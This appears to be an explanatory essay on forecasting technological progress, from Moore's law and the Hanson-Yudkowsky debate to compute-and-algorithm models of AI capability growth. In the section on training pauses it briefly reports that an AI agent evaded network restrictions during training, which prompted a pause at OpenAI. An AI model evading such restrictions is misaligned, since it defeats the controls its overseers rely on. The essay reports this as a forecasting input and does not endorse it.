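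A thermostat does something similar for a room. It keeps the temperature at 20 degrees by running the boiler for longer on cold days. Someone who knows only the room's past temperatures can forecast tomorrow's very well. But on a day so cold that the boiler runs constantly, the room's temperature starts to depend on the weather.

Research effort on chips grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If companies kept adjusting this and other inputs to maintain Moore's law, that would explain why it was easy to forecast. Such a trend can outlast many technologies, but only while somebody is willing to pay for the next step.

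Yudkowsky considers the idea that Intel steered toward the trend testable, since someone at the company would have had to make those decisions, but he saw no easy way to check it with public data. If Intel was steering, its spending should have been irregular while its chips improved at a regular rate. Steering can't explain the whole of Kurzweil's curve, however, because the engineers who replaced relays with vacuum tubes had no published trend to aim for.

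### Forecasts from the past

One famous trend is weak evidence about trends in general. Farmer and Lafond therefore collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each possible date in the past, they used the previous five yearly changes in cost to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

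Their basic model is a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

Here μ is the technology's average yearly change, which is negative if it is getting cheaper, and the shock is a random disturbance of typical size K. A forecaster estimates μ from m past changes and extends it τ years ahead. The typical error, on the logarithmic scale, is then

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate over the years. The second comes from estimating the drift from a limited record. For transistors, the cost fell by about 39% a year on average and K was 0.24, which gives the following results:

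| Years ahead | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, from 5 yearly changes | Typical error, from 37 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 12-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 148-fold | 3.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 11-fold | 3.8-fold |

Real errors are somewhat larger because good and bad years tend to come in runs, and Farmer and Lafond extend the formula to allow for this. The extended formula described the errors of very different technologies well. They acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but say this doesn't happen often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. In their view, a forecaster can capture the long-run trends "with no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories". This is good evidence for independence of prediction, at least for costs.

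Farmer and Lafond's results also suggest that a technology does not return to its old trend line, such as the line on a chart of Moore's law, after a bad year. They found that a random walk forecast better on average than the fitted line, especially over short periods. In a random walk, a bad year has a permanent effect, so the best forecast starts from the latest value rather than from the line.

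They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, so a steeper trend is not more dependable. The cost of milk in the United States fell by 2% a year, with shocks of about 2%, while shocks to the cost of transistors were about twelve times as large.

Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, often with records of only 10 to 20 years. Few series are long enough to include a succession of technologies like the one Kurzweil describes, so the study is better evidence that trends last than that they continue when one technology replaces another.

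### The date or the amount produced

Another test compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Wright's law gives experience a role in lowering costs, whereas Moore's law, in its general form, depends only on the date. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared these and several other laws on nearly the same set of technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecast best, "but Moore's law is not far behind". Farmer and Lafond call the result a rough tie, and add that Nagy and colleagues fitted lines instead of using a random walk.

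Algebra explains why the two laws are so close. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to Q^(−w), where Q is cumulative production. If Q grows exponentially at rate g, cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with a rate of w × g. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every two years, and both laws give the same forecast. But if demand collapses and the next doubling takes six years, Wright's law predicts a 20% fall over those six years, while Moore's law predicts 49%.

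Past data can distinguish a law in which cost falls with time from one in which it falls with production only if the growth rate of production has changed. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws' errors and finds that in the vast majority of cases they have the same sign and a similar size. An input model is therefore little more accurate than a time trend when its only input has grown steadily. It may still be much better for a decision that would change production, such as a subsidy for solar panels, provided that production drives the cost. Lower costs could also partly drive production, since cheaper products sell more.

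Farmer and Lafond expect that models that use data on production, patents or research spending will eventually forecast better than their own. They also recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical forecasts, although experts underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

Sometimes a new technology breaks a trend with a sudden jump. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in nearly forty historical trends, and by 2020 had counted ten that each amounted to more than a century of progress at the earlier pace. The first nuclear weapons, for example, released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. A century of data on chemical explosives would not have helped forecast this. Because the group was looking for jumps, its sample probably makes them seem more common than they are.

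### The trend that stopped in 2004

A processor's clock speed, the number of basic steps it takes per second, rose for decades along with the number of transistors, and either trend would have made a convincing chart of progress in computing. Writing in 2013, Yudkowsky notes that the trend in serial processor speed, how fast a chip performs one step after another, broke down in 2004, but the trend in transistor density, which Moore had originally observed, was still on track.

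Clock speeds stopped rising in step with transistor counts because of heat. Smaller transistors had needed less voltage, so engineers could run them faster without making the chip hotter. By the mid-2000s, lowering the voltage further made the transistors leak too much current, so a faster clock meant a hotter chip. Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them to put several processor cores on each chip, so that different parts of a job could run at the same time.

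Whether this kept computers improving depends on the job. Suppose cores can share 90% of the work and the other 10% has to run in sequence. On 16 cores of unchanged speed, the job takes 10% + 90%/16 of the original time, or about 16%, so it runs 6.4 times as fast. A job that the cores can share completely runs 16 times as fast, and one that they can't share at all runs no faster. Kurzweil's measure, computing power per dollar, counts an operation whichever core performs it, so it kept rising.

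A forecaster in 2003 who looked only at past clock speeds would have seen no reason to expect them to stop rising. Causal knowledge would have improved this forecast, because the heat from each square centimetre of chip gave a reason to expect a halt. But an engineer who tracked that heat might well have been wrong about transistor density. Many engineers expected physical limits to stop transistors from shrinking long before 2004, and their colleagues kept finding ways around those limits.

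### Curves that people choose afterwards

Clock speed also illustrates an objection to the whole argument from history, which is that a collection of famous smooth trends leaves out the ones that stopped. A writer charting computing progress in the 1990s might well have picked clock speed, but a writer today would pick transistors or calculations per dollar, because those trends are still going.

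Suppose people track 30 technology trends, each with a 10% chance of breaking in any decade. After 40 years, about 20 have never broken. A book that shows only those 20 contains 800 years of combined data without a break. Its readers might conclude that breaks almost never happen, but about 7 of the 20 will break in the next 40 years.

Farmer and Lafond's study is less open to this objection than a book of famous curves, since each of their forecasts uses only earlier data. But they chose the 53 technologies by looking at the complete records. They dropped 13 others, a fifth of the total, because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. These included crude oil and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Solar panels and nuclear power stations both arrived in the 1950s, and an investor at the time couldn't have known that one would stay in the sample and the other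 would drop out. Farmer and Lafond report that removing various parts of their data made little difference to the results. Even so, their error formula applies to technologies that are known to be improving, and anyone who uses it for a new measure should also allow for the chance that improvement will stop.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on what history permits

Even with a fair sample of past trends, people can disagree about how far to extend them. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about this on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Much of their argument about machine intelligence concerned whether patterns from a world of human researchers would hold once machines do the research.

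Hanson favoured what psychologists call the outside view, in which a forecaster looks at how similar cases turned out and ignores the details of the present one. Experiments support this for ordinary plans. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling last year's date than by imagining the steps, and imagining the steps in more detail makes them more optimistic and less accurate.

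In June 2008, Hanson applied the outside view to the largest changes in the history of growth. He listed the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Each began a period of faster growth. He inferred from this pattern that another transition was perhaps already due, and that it would take a few years at most and lead to growth with a doubling time of a week to a month.

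Yudkowsky distrusted any forecast that extends a trend past a change in its causes. He once asked Kurzweil about a chart on which Moore's law continued at the same pace past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would keep Moore's law going, though Yudkowsky notes that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may since have changed his mind. Yudkowsky thought the reply had cause and effect backwards, because better chips come from engineers who think about how to make them. An engineer who thought a million times faster than a human would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. To that engineer, the eighteen months between chip generations would feel like 1.5 million years, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why the next generation should still take eighteen months.

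The post *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares two hypotheses, that computers improve exponentially with calendar time and that they improve exponentially with the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so thinking time has kept pace with calendar time and both hypotheses fit all of the data equally well. Their predictions differ only if the researchers speed up. The choice is like the one between Moore's law, which relates improvement to calendar time, and Wright's law, which relates it to cumulative production.

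Under the second hypothesis, engineers who run on the chips they design would complete the first doubling in 18 months, the next in 9, the next in 4.5, and infinitely many within three years. Yudkowsky calls this calculation naive and doesn't believe the figure. Hanson objected in the comments that the model was "extremely stark" and left out items that even the simplest standard growth models contain.

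Hanson's main reply was that a description can be useful without going into detailed causes. To predict how hard a hammer hits, for example, we look at its length and the weight of its head. To predict whether it will sell, we look at its price, and to judge it as a wall decoration, we look at its texture and colour. Each description suits its purpose despite omitting nearly everything about the hammer. Economists had spent decades testing their concepts of innovation and growth on many systems, and Hanson trusted these more than concepts that Yudkowsky had devised for a single future event. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones.

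Hanson gave Douglas Engelbart's work as an example of a plausible causal story that failed. In the 1960s Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build even better ones. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The reasoning was sound and the tools were years ahead of their time, yet the team gained no lasting lead over anyone else and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not sped up his engineers enough for the process to sustain itself. That may be right, but Yudkowsky gave this explanation decades after the outcome, and Hanson's complaint was about how accurately such stories predict outcomes.

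Yudkowsky questioned where Hanson's categories came from, since anyone who puts human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one heading has already assumed most of the conclusion. He also thought the hammer examples relied on hidden causal reasoning. Hanson had judged the trouble of carrying a hammer by its volume and mass, but a thin pin ten feet long has little of either and is very awkward to carry. We see the problem at once because we imagine putting the pin in a toolbox. Causal knowledge can also let us predict what will happen in a case nobody has observed. A chemist who knows how coniine, the poison in hemlock, acts on nerves and muscles can predict that it will kill Socrates without having seen anyone drink it.

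Yudkowsky agreed that the outside view works for Christmas shopping. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, he suggests that the outside view gradually becomes less reliable as the cases become less alike. Someone who has watched many people sleep can be fairly sure how long the next person will sleep, but should be less sure about a cat.

Hanson's own list of four transitions gives different forecasts depending on whether one compares the gaps between transitions or the growth rates. By his rough dates, the gaps were about 600 million, 2 million and 10,000 years, so each was 200 to 300 times shorter than the one before. If the gaps had kept shrinking at that rate, the next transition would have come before 1850. Hanson's forecast uses growth rates, which may well be the better guide. But a forecaster needs some theory of why the transitions occurred to choose between the two.

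### The call for microfoundations

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky compared the dispute to an episode in economics. For years, high inflation in the United States had coincided with low unemployment. When the central bank tried to exploit this by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect it, and high inflation no longer came with low unemployment. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a forecast of a new policy's effects must rest on things the policy leaves unchanged, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Economists say that such a model has microfoundations. By the same reasoning, a forecast of what faster researchers would do must rest on something that stays the same when researchers get faster, so it can't rest on the calendar dates of past inventions.

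The first nuclear reactor is the report's clearest case of a causal model beating a trend. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps from a pile of uranium and graphite. At each step the neutron level rose and then settled. Before the last step, Fermi predicted that the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. A trend model fitted to the earlier steps would have predicted another plateau, but Fermi understood how many new neutrons each fission would lead to. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody has comparable knowledge of how intelligence improves, and he hoped only for rougher answers, such as whether growth would speed up or die out.

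Yudkowsky's report lists many growth records that seem to conflict. In chess, for instance, exponentially more computing power brings only a linear gain in rating, while Intel spent exponentially more on research and got exponentially better chips. Yudkowsky argues that it makes no sense to pick the record that most resembles AI, because all of them are true and a good model should be compatible with every one.

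For chess, such a model would treat a program's strength as a function of computing power and the time engineers have spent improving it. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion arithmetic operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor with about a fifth of that speed. On a chart of ratings against dates, the improvement could have come from either chips or programming, but the ratings and speeds together suggest that most of it came from programming. The comparison overstates the contribution of programming, though, because Deep Blue also had 480 special chess chips that a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

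Yudkowsky proposed that each side first write down its view as a set of possible curves linking investment to results. It should then state which past observations would rule out which curves, and how regular it assumes the curves are. The forecast comes from all the curves that survive, so it should be vague if they differ widely. He also argued that, because Moore's law was very steady, the method should at least be able to produce an equally steady forecast from its record. A method that can't is making too little use of the evidence. After each view had been through this process, someone could combine them in one table of assumptions and consequences.

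To make his case, Hanson would have to fix his measure and his list of comparable events before looking at the answer, and then show that the same method would have worked in the past. He could, for example, predict the growth rate of the industrial era from data that end in 1700. Even a successful prediction would not test what happens when the researchers themselves become faster or better, because, as Yudkowsky points out, people with essentially the same brains have made every technological advance on record. Hanson would also need evidence from other large changes in research, such as growth in the number of researchers or faster communication between them.

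Yudkowsky has to supply the curves he asked for. His strongest point is that we cannot tell from the data whether progress depends on calendar time or thinking time, so the past steadiness of Moore's law is no evidence that it would keep the same pace if researchers thought faster. But this does not show how much faster progress would become. He admits that his own model gave only an upward direction and that he had too little data for numbers. To persuade someone like Hanson, he would need a curve for the difficulty of making better chips that fits both the steady doubling and the rising cost of research, and also predicts something new about ordinary chip-making.

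Yudkowsky came close to proposing such a test in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, when he asked how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, then ten years old. He guessed that a doubling would take 19 months instead of 18. A reader replied that the work would be impossible because a modern chip is too complex to simulate on such old machines. Yudkowsky thought Intel could link many old computers together at a modest cost. Neither of them worked at Intel, but a chip maker's records of how much its engineers spend on computing and how long they wait for results could help settle the question.

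## Explaining capability growth by compute, algorithms and data

Yudkowsky asked both sides for curves that link investment to results. Researchers can measure part of such a curve for language models because developers often train the same kind of model in several sizes. Comparing these models shows how much extra computation alone improves performance. An input model of AI progress starts with this relationship, adds an estimate of how fast methods improve, and converts the total into a capability score.

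### From training compute to a score

A scaling law describes how a model's errors shrink as its training grows. In pretraining, a model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The loss above that floor falls by a fixed percentage each time training compute doubles. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and found that the loss above the floor was proportional to compute^(−0.093). Doubling the compute therefore cut it by about 6%, and a tenfold increase cut it by about 19%.

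Developers get this benefit only if they divide the compute sensibly between a larger network and more training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule developers call Chinchilla scaling. An earlier rule had recommended less text.

Ho and colleagues linked compute to capability using three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in a family differ in size but share the same data and methods, and their capability scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On the current scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the average slope is about 2.8 points per doubling of compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, fitted a line across many models in Epoch AI's data and found a slope of about 4.5 points per doubling. Newer models tend to have better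 methods as well as more compute, so a slope fitted across models from different years may include some gains that came from better methods.

Better methods enter the input model as a multiplier. If a new method reaches the old score with a third of the compute, each unit of physical compute is worth three of the old ones. With T for training compute and A for the efficiency of the methods, effective compute is A × T, and

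capability = constant + s × log2(A × T)

where s is the number of points per doubling. The yearly gain is then a weighted sum:

points per year = s × (doublings of T per year) + s × (doublings of A per year)

The two weights are equal because doubling efficiency has the same effect in the formula as doubling compute. Most estimates also count better training data as part of A, since it too lowers the compute needed for a given score.

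### When compute growth halves

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 2.3 doublings a year. If efficiency triples every year, or 1.6 doublings, and each doubling of compute or efficiency adds 4.5 points to the ECI, then the ECI rises by 17.6 points a year. That is slightly more than the roughly 16 points a year that Ho and colleagues found for the period after April 2024.

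Now suppose that chips become scarce and compute doubles only half as often. The result depends on what happens to the methods:

| | Compute per year | Efficiency per year | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 5× | 3× | 17.6 |
| Methods keep improving at the old pace | 2.2× | 3× | 12.4 |
| Methods slow down in proportion | 2.2× | 1.7× | 8.8 |

A compute shortage might slow the improvement of methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Over three years, the ECI would rise by 53 points without a shortage. With one, it would rise by 37 if methods kept improving at the same pace and by 26 if their improvement slowed in proportion to compute. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how much compute will be available therefore needs a theory of how researchers improve their methods.

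### Several explanations for one straight line

Past scores can't confirm the values in this example. If compute has always grown fivefold a year, many combinations of slope and efficiency growth produce the same line. In the following table, methods improve at a pace that does not depend on compute:

| Points per doubling | Efficiency growth per year | Past ECI growth per year | If compute growth halves | If compute stops growing |
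|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 | none | 17.6 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 3× | 17.6 | 12.4 | 7.1 |
| 2.8 | 16× | 17.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 |

All three versions fit the past equally well, and so does a trend model that adds 17.6 points per calendar year. Statisticians call this an identification problem. As with Moore's law and Wright's law, the versions give different forecasts only if the input departs from its past trend.

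Ho and colleagues avoid part of the problem by estimating the slope within a single family, where methods are constant. They then attribute any gains not explained by compute to better methods. But the slope differs between families. The LLaMA 2 models gain more from each doubling of compute than the LLaMA 3.1 models do, so the LLaMA 2 slope implies that efficiency grows fourfold a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 slope implies twentyfold. Ho and colleagues do not know why the families differ. Their central estimate is sixfold a year, with a range from no growth to fiftyfold.

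Robert Lucas's objection to economic forecasts applies to this trend. The 17.6 points a year partly reflect developers' decision to buy five times as much compute every year. If they can't or won't continue, the slope changes, however well the trend fitted past data. An input model can allow for the change in T, but its forecast is reliable only if s and the growth of A stay the same under the new conditions.

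In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training for models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, after an agent had evaded network restrictions during training, the company announced a wider pause that covered other training of its most capable models, and testing them or running them with tools.

A trend model has no variable for such events. In the input model, a training pause holds T constant. Two weeks without progress would leave scores about 0.7 ECI points below the trend, which is too little to detect in published scores. The company keeps its chips during a pause, and its researchers may keep improving methods with smaller models. The next large run can then start with a higher A, and scores may return to the old trend. Scores can't recover this way during a lasting chip shortage, because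 T stays lower. The September pause could also have slowed the growth of A, since OpenAI's researchers use agents in their own work.

A pause at one company need not affect the best score in the world if its competitors continue. OpenAI's pauses also seem to have been brief. By mid-November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed tests of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. These pauses were too short to show which row of the table is right.

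### Making the time horizon follow compute

The fullest forecast of a compute slowdown is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). They start from the fact that METR's time horizon and the compute that developers used for research and training both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, with the time horizon doubling about every seven months. Their compute figures are for OpenAI, whose spending they reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's data and converted into arithmetic operations.

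Their model has two equations. With H for the time horizon and E for the compute used in experiments, they are:

H = F(A × T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

In the first equation, F can be any smooth function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second is Jones's equation for the growth of technology, with experimental compute in place of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research so tightly that extra human or AI labour makes no difference.

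This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without limit while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the closed equations for AI research, better algorithms supplied more research labour, which could push the exponent r above 1. Here, A has no effect on E. With E constant, r is 1 − β, which is below 1 for every positive β. Whitfill and colleagues therefore say that the forecast holds only until a software-only singularity begins, if one ever does.

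The derivation takes three steps. Let g stand for the growth rate of a quantity, and let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The first equation then gives

g(H) = γ × (g(T) + g(A))

Next, dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, this ratio settles down only when its top and bottom grow equally fast, which happens when

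g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that A moves halfway to this steady rate within months. Finally, they assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of the total compute, so that T and E grow at the same rate. This gives

g(H) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(total compute)

The horizon and total compute both grew at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

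The causal part of the conclusion comes from the assumptions. Two straight lines would also appear if the horizon depended on talented staff or better data that happened to increase steadily over the same years. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues consider one such case, in which human researchers also matter. If the number of researchers keeps growing at OpenAI's rate of 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

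Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether γ is constant, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family share the same methods but differ in training compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. They also ran METR's own tasks on the Llama models, but less carefully than METR normally does. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. This rose to 95% after they adjusted for the Llama models all being trained on the same amount of text. The slope was 0.454, so a tenfold increase in compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

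The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families, and the line flattens slightly at the top. It also tests only the link from training compute to the horizon. The assumption that progress in methods slows when growth in experimental compute slows was not tested, though it more than doubles the effect of compute in the calculation.

### A seven-year delay and what could change it

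Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending forecast up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace of the forecast's final year. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows.

With the slowdown, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% time horizon of one month arrives seven years later than it would if the trend continued. The second delay is longer because the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings after the slowdown begins. For example, if each doubling takes 7 months before 2028 and 21 months afterwards, every doubling still needed in 2028 adds 14 months of delay. A milestone two doublings away is then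 28 months late, and one five doublings away is almost six years late.

The delays would be even longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. When Whitfill and colleagues used a curve that allows for it, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

A larger spending plan would shorten the delays by postponing the slowdown. In the example where the doubling time rises from 7 to 21 months, postponing the slowdown by one year allows another 1.7 doublings at the fast pace and brings every later milestone forward by two years. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 show OpenAI's compute spending growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Compute should be growing faster than spending, because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve. There is no sign yet of the slowdown, but Whitfill and colleagues did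 not expect one before about 2028, so its absence fits their projection and the simple trend equally well.

The supply of chips could limit such plans. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the world total grows 2.5-fold a year and OpenAI's compute grows fourfold a year, a share of 12.5% becomes 51% by the end of 2028, compared with 22% if OpenAI's compute grows threefold a year. A leading company can therefore outgrow the chip industry for several years by taking a larger share, but fourfold growth could not continue far into the 2030s unless chip production grew faster.

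The recent time horizons are a greater problem for the theory than the spending plans. In OpenAI's data, compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate. METR later estimated that the horizon has grown 17-fold a year for models released since 2024, so under the theory compute should also have grown about 17-fold a year. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, and cheaper computation can't plausibly make up the difference. Even if METR's choice of tasks exaggerates the recent pace, something besides the amount of compute seems to have lengthened the horizon.

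### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers don't observe A directly. They estimate how much capability compute should have produced and attribute the rest to better methods, so any error in the estimated effect of compute becomes an error in A. Cunningham and colleagues point out that economists measure productivity in the same way, as the part of growth that labour and capital don't explain.

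The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which used hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given pretraining loss fell about threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached a similar figure from the cost of running models. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell fivefold to tenfold a year, or about threefold after counting only open models, to exclude the effects of competition, and removing the fall in hardware prices. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all kinds of training, including reinforcement learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the top of the range.

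| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Range | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | | 8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× | 7 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 5 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 4 months |
| MIRI | 60× | | 2 months |

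The MIRI estimate measures catch-up progress by tracking, for each capability level, the least training compute any developer has used so far to reach it. It then averages the results with subjective weights. In comments on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author prefers the median over the capability levels because a few extreme cases affect it less. Three of the levels discussed there have rates of 17-fold to 26-fold.

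Matching an existing model's capabilities can take much less compute than reaching them first. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Distillation is much less useful to the developer of the best model, who has no better model to imitate.

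The ECI allows a rough check. At 4.5 points per doubling, a 60-fold yearly gain in efficiency would add 27 points a year without extra compute, but the best score rose by only about 16. At 2.8 points per doubling, it would add 16.5 points, so none of the rise would be due to extra compute. A 60-fold yearly gain is therefore hard to believe for the leading models, though it may well describe how quickly others can follow them.

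Even the lower estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI reports an objection from Parker Whitfill to models that predict efficiency from the date alone, which assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, it is easy to attribute gains from one to the other. Whitfill argued that the true growth rate of efficiency might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

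Changes in model design may not explain efficiency gains as large as these estimates. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of tenfold a year implies that efficiency improved about a million times, yet their designs are not very different. Epoch AI, following an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, finds it plausible that much of the improvement came from training data. Developers have replaced raw web pages with filtered text, and they increasingly write or generate examples for the tasks they care about. Better data would also explain why capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little.

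If Millidge is right, a forecaster needs to treat data as a separate input. Developers may benefit from filtering the web only once, but they can buy more examples and practice tasks for reinforcement learning as their revenue grows. If a model combines both with algorithms in a single term, A, a forecaster can't see that the gains from filtering may be running out while the supply of examples and tasks is still growing.

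### Gains that appear only at scale

Efficiency may also not be a single number. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their effects partly overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over the LSTM, an older type of network, gives a factor of 21.7, but all of them together gave only 7.9.

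They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute increased, so its advantage was larger at lower losses. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending both trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 gives an estimate that the early Transformer is 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

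Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the moves to Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, whose benefits depend on how much compute is used. With the compute of a small experiment, the gain over about a decade might have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies for ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one good algorithm's advantage over an old method may keep growing because developers use it with more and more compute, and a researcher may mistake this for a steady supply of new algorithms.

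The measured rate of progress depends on which design the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. These models become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so their yearly progress by that comparison is zero.

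*Algorithmic progress in language models* had considered changes in the steepness of the scaling law but left them out of its main results because they seemed negligible in the data. That data came from models that developers had chosen to train, and few would have spent a large budget on an old design. Experiments are better suited to this question, but the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figure is for about 10^22. Epoch AI is wary of extrapolating across five orders of magnitude and of relying so heavily on one paper. Cunningham and colleagues, however, consider the case against a single efficiency multiplier conclusive.

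They use an extreme example to show the consequences. In the usual model, capability is A × T. In their alternative, it is min(A, T) × T, where min means the smaller of the two, so better methods help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose that A and T both quadruple every year until compute stops growing after year 3:

| Year | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
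| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 5 | 256 | 16 | 4,096 | 256 |

The two models agree exactly while compute grows. When that growth stops, capability keeps quadrupling in one model and stays at 256 in the other. An input model that separates compute from algorithms can therefore have the same weakness as a trend model.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that causation may run the other way. Researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount, and progress might recover. Lucas's objection therefore applies to the input model too, because the growth of A would change with developers' expectations about T.

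### GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 lets us test an input model because it departed from OpenAI's earlier pattern of scaling. Until 2025, each whole-numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining to continue that pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the news site Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A forecaster who predicted GPT-5's ability from its training compute alone would have expected it to be weaker than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was much stronger.

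Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Most models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The reinforcement-learning methods of late 2024 made post-training far more productive, so a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, post-training spending stays at $2 million while the pretraining needed for the same performance falls from $200 million to $20 million. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a larger model, but this would have required more experiments and more data at a time when competitors were catching up.

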